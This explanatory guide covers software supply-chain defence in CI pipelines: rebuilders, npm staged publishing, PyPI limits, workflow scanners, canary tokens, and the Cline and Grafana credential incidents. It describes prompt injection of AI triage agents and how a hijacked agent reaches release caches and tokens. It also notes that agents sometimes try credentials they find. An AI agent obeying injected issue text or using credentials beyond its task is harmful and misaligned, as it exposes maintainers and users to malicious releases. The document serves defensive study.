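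This works only if the systems are independent. Two jobs that restore the same GitHub cache could produce the same malicious package. A second pipeline provider with its own downloads and separate administrators is a better check, but the project then has to maintain two build environments and find the cause whenever harmless differences stop a release.

Outside groups, which SLSA calls rebuilders, can also do the second build. They build open-source packages from the published source on their own machines and offer the results from their own repositories. Users who installed from a trusted rebuilder would have avoided the TanStack malware, because the poisoned cache existed only in TanStack's pipeline. However, they would have to trust the rebuilder's security instead, and might wait longer for new versions.

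Two matching builds can still be malicious. If a maintainer has merged an agent's harmful change, or both systems download the same compromised dependency, both builds will include the harmful code. Rebuilding detects only interference with the build, so the project still needs to review its source code and dependencies.

### Approval at the registry

TanStack's maintainers complained that trusted publishing offered no review of individual releases and that "any code path in the workflow can mint a publish-capable token". Eleven days after the attack, npm addressed the lack of review by making staged publishing generally available. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes a queue that holds a finished package, which users can't install until a maintainer approves it.

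The pipeline can add a package to the queue automatically, with trusted publishing or any type of token. The approver must pass a two-factor login check on npm's website or in its command-line tool. A hijacked publishing job can stage a malicious package but can't pass this check by itself. Projects need version 11.15.0 or later of the command-line tool. If a package doesn't exist yet, npm immediately publishes an empty placeholder version, so its name becomes public before anyone approves the package's contents.

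Approval at the registry has an advantage over approval on GitHub because a GitHub token can't approve a package in npm's queue. In the second attack on LiteLLM, the attacker approved the malicious release with an engineer's stolen GitHub token. A project that wants two approvers can require one person to approve the publishing job on GitHub and a different person to approve the staged package on npm. The attacker would then need access to both people's accounts. Waiting for two people could delay an urgent security fix, though.

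The npm approver should know which releases to expect. TanStack's maintainers would probably have been suspicious of 42 unexpected packages from a failed run. A malicious file in a planned release is much harder to notice, so approvers can compare the staged package's hash with the one the build job reported and, if the build is reproducible, with the hash from an independent build. They should not rely on an agent's description of the package, for the same reasons that apply to deployments.

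Projects have to opt in to staged publishing and change their release command to use it. This alone may not stop an attacker, because malware with an identity token can try the ordinary publishing command instead. The approval step protects users only if npm refuses direct uploads from the workflow. Maintainers also need to remove any old token that can publish without approval, including copies on their own computers.

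PyPI has no equivalent yet. Its current upload system makes each file available as soon as the upload succeeds. *PEP 694* (Warsaw, Stufft and Durbin, 2022) proposes a replacement that would let maintainers upload and test a release before publishing it. It was still a draft when it was last put up for discussion in July 2026.

In *Pre-Pep*, cjames23 suggested adding staged releases separately because that replacement will take time. One participant objected that the feature would have to be optional under the current upload system, so anyone trying to publish malware would skip it. Another wanted PyPI to let projects require manual approval, which would avoid this problem if a stolen publishing credential couldn't change the setting. Without such a requirement, staging mainly helps maintainers catch their own mistakes.

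PyPI has added a narrower protection. A Python release can consist of several files, and maintainers could previously add more at any time, so an attacker with a stolen token could add a malicious file to an old version that users considered safe. *PyPI now rejects new files after 14 days* reports that PyPI no longer accepts new files for releases more than 14 days old. This protects users who stay on an old version, but an attacker can still publish a new one.

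A Python project has to put human approval before the upload. It can require a reviewer for the protected environment that its publishing job uses, and name that environment in PyPI's trusted publishing rule. This stops a hijacked build job from publishing, because the job can't enter the environment. It doesn't stop an attacker who has a reviewer's GitHub token, or malware in the publishing job after the reviewer approves it. For a package with many users, a maintainer could instead upload the finished file by hand from a computer used for little else, after comparing its hash with an independent build. The project would then depend on that computer and on a PyPI token or password, and would lose the automatic link between the package and the workflow that built it.

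## Testing the separation and revoking leaked credentials

The invented project now depends on many settings, and a mistake in any of them could reconnect the agent to a release credential. Someone reviewing the work can ask for evidence on four points. Their order matters because the other checks are irrelevant while the agent's own job holds a publishing token.

| Check | Evidence that passes it |
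|---|---|
| 1. No job that handles untrusted text has a release credential | A list of each such job's secrets, token permissions, right to request identity tokens and saved logins, with nothing that can publish, deploy or sign |
| 2. No cache or executable output passes from such a job to a release job | The log of a release run that restores no cache, and a list of every file and value the release jobs accept, with the job that produced it and the check it goes through |
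| 3. Trust rules accept only the intended job | A copy of each rule from the registry or cloud provider, and refused requests from the agent's workflow and from a side branch |
| 4. The agent can't edit or start a release workflow | Refused attempts, using the agent's job token, to push to the release branch, move a release tag and start the release workflow |

Cline's triage job failed only the second check, because it shared a cache with the nightly releases. A reviewer who stopped after the first check would have approved the job.

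A refused request is better evidence than a screenshot of a settings page because it shows what the settings do. But a typo could also make the request fail, so the reviewer should see the same request succeed from the job that is supposed to make it. The evidence goes out of date whenever somebody changes a workflow or adds a credential.

### How accurate workflow scanners are

Static analysis is the easiest way to start. A scanner reads the workflow files without running them and reports risky patterns, such as excessive token permissions or untrusted text inside a shell command. In *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows*, Fares, Gamage and Baudry (2026) ran nine open-source scanners on 2,722 workflows from large technology companies. They also labelled 54 of the workflows by hand and found 448 weaknesses, of which 330 were dependencies not pinned to a fixed version.

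The labelled workflows contained 71 weaknesses of the seven types that the scanners poutine and zizmor both cover. Poutine had a precision of 0.57 (the share of its reports that were real weaknesses) and a recall of 0.11 (the share of the real weaknesses that it reported), so it found about 8 weaknesses with 14 reports. Zizmor had a precision of 0.23 and a recall of 0.59, so it found about 42 with roughly 180 reports.

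Fares and colleagues recommend poutine and the syntax checker actionlint as a basic combination for every project. For an audit of release workflows, zizmor is a better starting point, because a false report takes only a few minutes to dismiss, while a missed weakness can lead to a malicious release. The exact figures are uncertain, though, because the labelled workflows contained only three risky triggers and four exposed secrets, and the scanner versions dated from the first half of 2025.

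Scanners also have to recognise agents. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents TaintAWI, a scanner that traces a stranger's text into an agent's instructions and the agent's output into later scripts. The researchers ran it on 13,392 workflows that use AI components and confirmed by hand that 496 of its 519 reports described exploitable vulnerabilities, a precision of 95.6 per cent. One of these vulnerabilities was in the repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

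Four other scanners each raised at least 831 alerts but found between 66 and 78 of the 496 cases. None detected the route through an agent's output, which was present in 419 cases. This comparison favours TaintAWI because all 496 cases came from its own reports. The researchers checked 400 alerts that only the other scanners had raised and found 13 real weaknesses that TaintAWI had missed.

"Exploitable" is also a broad category here and includes cases where an outsider can influence only a label or a comment. Wang and colleagues excluded cache poisoning from their study, so a tool like theirs could flag a triage agent such as Cline's but would not show its connection to the nightly release.

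A scanner that reads only workflow files can't complete the third check, because the trust rules are stored at the registry or cloud provider. It also can't detect an environment's approval settings or a forgotten publishing token on somebody's laptop, so the other tests are still needed after a clean scan.

### Test instructions in a disposable copy

To test the pipeline live, the maintainers copy the repository into a separate organisation, replace every credential with a worthless one, and set a spending limit on the model key. They then open an issue from an account with no rights in the copy, asking the agent to do something harmless but forbidden, such as creating a marker file. Finally, they check whether the file or any of the worthless credentials appears where it shouldn't. Isbarov and colleagues automated this method in GitInject, and Khan used a repository copy to test Cline's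 triage agent.

If the agent ignores the instruction, the maintainers learn something about the model but almost nothing about the separation. They should therefore repeat the test, replacing the agent with a script that acts as a fully hijacked agent would. The script tries to request an identity token, save a marker in the cache under the release job's key, push to the release branch and start the release workflow. If the marker appears in the release job or any of the other attempts succeeds, the pipeline has failed the test, however well the model resists injection.

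Tests in the copy are reliable only if its settings match the original's. GitHub doesn't copy secrets, so somebody has to recreate them along with the environments and branch rules, and may accidentally correct a mistake that still exists in the original. The copy also can't be used to test the cloud provider's trust rule. The rule names the real repository, so the provider would reject jobs from the copy even if the rule accepted every job in the original. That test has to run in the real repository, using a small job that requests the deployment role and stops once it gets a response.

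Live tests can also miss attacks nobody thought to try, but unlike a scanner, they cover behaviour that isn't written in any workflow file, such as TanStack's read-only job being able to save a cache.

### Decoy credentials

Defenders use scanners and live tests to look for weaknesses before an attack. They can also plant a decoy credential, often called a canary token, to detect a theft that has already happened. The decoy looks like a real key but gives no access, and any attempt to use it sends the owner an alert. Thinkst's *A “Safety Net” for AWS Canarytokens* (2022) describes fake Amazon keys that a defender can leave in a text file. If each job has its own decoy, the alert also shows which job the thief took it from.

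Grafana Labs had placed thousands of decoys in its code and infrastructure before an attack in April 2025. According to its *Grafana security update* (2025), an attacker exploited a newly enabled workflow to steal tokens from a public repository, then used one to repeat the attack on four private repositories. The attacker also tried a decoy, which alerted the security team on a Saturday. The team removed the workflow, replaced the exposed tokens and checked that the old ones no longer worked. The attacker had meanwhile deleted the fork, pull requests and run records. Grafana Labs believes it would have noticed the attack later without the decoys.

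An attacker who recognises a decoy can avoid it. Ayrey of Truffle Security, which makes the credential scanner TruffleHog, examined about 500 decoy Amazon keys in public repositories and traced them to roughly half a dozen Amazon accounts. TruffleHog can now recognise such keys without setting off the alarm, which helps thieves as well as defenders scanning their own code. By Thinkst's own standard, a decoy has failed if an attacker can identify it without alerting the defender. A project can create decoys in its own cloud account, which no public list is likely to include, but it has to run the alerts itself.

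A decoy also raises no alert if the thief uses only the real credentials. The TanStack malware published its packages from inside the release job within minutes, so even an immediate alert would have left the maintainers little time to react. Agents sometimes try credentials they find even when no attacker is involved, which can cause false alarms. Maintainers should still investigate these alarms, because they show that the agent can read credentials in its environment.

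### What to do after a hijack

Once maintainers suspect that an attacker has controlled a step, they should work through the following actions in order.

| Action | Finished when |
|---|---|
| Stop the workflows | No run is active or able to start, and the logs are saved outside the repository |
| List the exposed credentials | The list covers every job reachable from the hijacked step |
| Revoke them | The issuer of each credential has cancelled the exposed value |
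| Prove that the old ones fail | A harmless request with each exposed value returns an authentication error |
| Clear caches and replace reused machines | Nothing that the hijacked step could have altered is still in use |
| Compare published packages with the source | Every version since the earliest possible exposure matches a reviewed commit and a release run |

Maintainers can use the map of the pipeline to list the exposed credentials. They should include every credential the attacker could have reached, even if the logs show no theft, because the attacker may have deleted the logs or copied a secret without leaving a trace. They should also look for changes that would preserve the attacker's access after the credentials are revoked, such as a new trusted identity at the cloud provider.

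A project has to revoke the old credentials and clean the machines before it creates new credentials. At Trivy, the attacker may have used a still-valid token to read the replacements as the team created them. In an emergency, a project may have to go without releases for a day or more to avoid this.

GitHub doesn't show a secret's value after it has been saved, so maintainers who overwrite an old token may have no copy left to test whether it still works. They can instead revoke the token at the registry first, then run a small job on a fresh machine that uses the stored token to ask the registry which account it belongs to. The registry should reject the request. They store the new token only after this rejection, and the same request should then succeed. A failure caused by a network error or a missing permission doesn't prove that the old token was revoked.

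For a signing key, the maintainers instead have to check that a user's system rejects a file signed with the old key. Temporary cloud sessions may continue after a trust rule changes, so the maintainers must block them at the provider or wait for them to expire.

For the last action, maintainers download each published version and compare it with a package built from the matching commit. If the build isn't reproducible, someone will have to explain some harmless differences. A valid provenance attestation can't replace this comparison, as the TanStack packages showed.

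### How Cline revoked the wrong token

Cline carried out most of these actions after Khan published his findings on 9 February 2026. It removed the vulnerable workflows and replaced its tokens for the Visual Studio Code Marketplace and OpenVSX. But Rizwan reports that somebody deleted the wrong npm token. The team then checked npm's management page for the organisation, which listed no active tokens, although the exposed token still worked.

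Khan passed on the anonymous claim about working Cline credentials, and on 11 February Cline replied that it had replaced all its publishing credentials and that the old ones were no longer valid. It had also audited its releases up to 9 February and found none that were unauthorised, though an audit of past releases can't show whether a thief still has a token that could publish the next one.

On 17 February at 11:26 UTC, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The main program was identical to the previous version, but a new install script also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. Cline released a clean version at 19:23, deprecated 2.3.0 and revoked the right token. The unauthorised version had been available for about eight hours and downloaded roughly 4,000 times. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft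 saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

Rizwan considers the added software, OpenClaw, harmless because it is a legitimate project. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, is more worried because OpenClaw has broad access to the computer and keeps running in the background. Either way, the thief could have used the same token to publish something much worse.

Testing the exposed token with a single request on 9 February would have revealed the mistake eight days before the release. The message Khan forwarded gave Cline another chance to catch it, because it specifically said that the credentials still worked. Cline now requires staff to test the revoked credential itself or match its fingerprint, and no longer accepts a management page as proof.

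The warning signs were easy to detect automatically. Likhith's company, StepSecurity, flagged the package 14 minutes after publication. A user account, rather than GitHub Actions, had published it, and it had no provenance and contained a new install script. Endor Labs detected the same signs. A similar alert sent directly to Cline's maintainers could have saved most of the eight hours if somebody had been available to act on it.

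Checking which account published each version would not have been enough to identify a malicious release. In its first audit, Cline was reassured that authorised accounts had published every npm version, but the thief's version also came from one of Cline's accounts, because the stolen token belonged to that account. In its later audit, Cline compared the npm packages with the source code, file by file, and matched each editor extension to a tag and a workflow run.

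Likhith says that all earlier genuine versions had used trusted publishing. This is hard to reconcile with the npm token that Khan found in the nightly workflow, or with Rizwan's account, which lists the exclusive use of identity tokens among the changes made after the incident. Cline may have used both methods for a time. Either way, switching to trusted publishing had not disabled the old token.

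### What Grafana Labs missed

In May 2026, Grafana Labs missed one credential when it replaced those exposed in an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Grafana Labs Says Code Breach Stemmed from TanStack Attack* reports that the company's pipeline automatically installed a malicious TanStack package, which stole workflow tokens. Grafana Labs says the first malicious code reached its runners at 19:21 UTC on 11 May, less than a minute after TanStack's first malicious package appeared on npm. The company noticed the activity that day and replaced the credentials it believed the malware could have reached.

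Grafana Labs (2026) later found that it had wrongly judged one GitHub workflow to be unaffected and that a credential had remained valid.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 May, 07:21 | The attacker makes a first malicious commit through grafana-delivery-bot, an automation account |
| 14 May, 13:28 | The attacker starts copying repositories |
| 15 May, 20:57 | The attacker publishes a ransom demand |
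| 16 May, 08:30 | Grafana's security team learns of the demand |
| 16 May, 17:39 | The team confirms the compromise |
| 17 May, 23:23 | The team confirms that it has replaced or suspended the last credential the attacker might have reached |

The attacker copied all of Grafana's repositories, including private code and internal business information. Grafana refused to pay, and its investigation found no access to customers' production systems.

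The bot made its first malicious commit about six hours before the copying began. An alert for commits the bot made outside its usual workflow could have given the team time to suspend it. An alert for one account copying many repositories would have come later but could still have limited the loss. Instead, the team learned of the breach from the ransom demand, two days after the first commit. The published timeline includes no alarm from a decoy, although decoys had worked well the year before. The attacker already had a credential that could read the repositories, so copying them didn't require trying any of the keys inside.

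Grafana already had particular reason to check everything the bot could reach, because Kurmi had found that the workflow exploited in April 2025 used a private key for an account of the same name. That finding doesn't show that the old key was still valid in 2026. Grafana says it replaced the tokens exposed in 2025, and it attributes the later leak to the TanStack malware.

The scanners Grafana adopted after the 2025 attack were not designed to catch this one. According to its review of the 2025 attack, also titled *Grafana security update* (2025), the company made zizmor, TruffleHog and Gato-X, a tool that finds exploitable workflows, part of its routine checks. Grafana Labs' *How to detect vulnerable GitHub Actions at scale with Zizmor* (2025) says zizmor was running for all repositories by June 2025. These tools look for unsafe workflows and exposed credentials, but a safe workflow can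 still install a malicious package. Refusing npm packages less than two days old, the default in StepSecurity's product, would have helped more, though it slows updates and requires an exception for urgent fixes.

The repair took much longer than the first response. Grafana suspended all its GitHub applications and froze all but critical code changes and deployments on 18 May. Staff scanned 1,200 repositories, audited 280 applications and reviewed thousands of pull requests. From 26 May, the company reopened repositories one at a time, after a full review and a switch to short-lived tokens issued by a broker.

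Grafana has not explained why it first judged the workflow unaffected. During the first response, a team could classify a workflow as unaffected only if its logs show that it neither installed the malicious package nor used a machine or file from a job that did. If the logs are inconclusive, the team should replace the workflow's credentials. This takes a lot of work in a large organisation, but Grafana eventually replaced or suspended every credential the attacker might have reached, after the attacker had copied the code.
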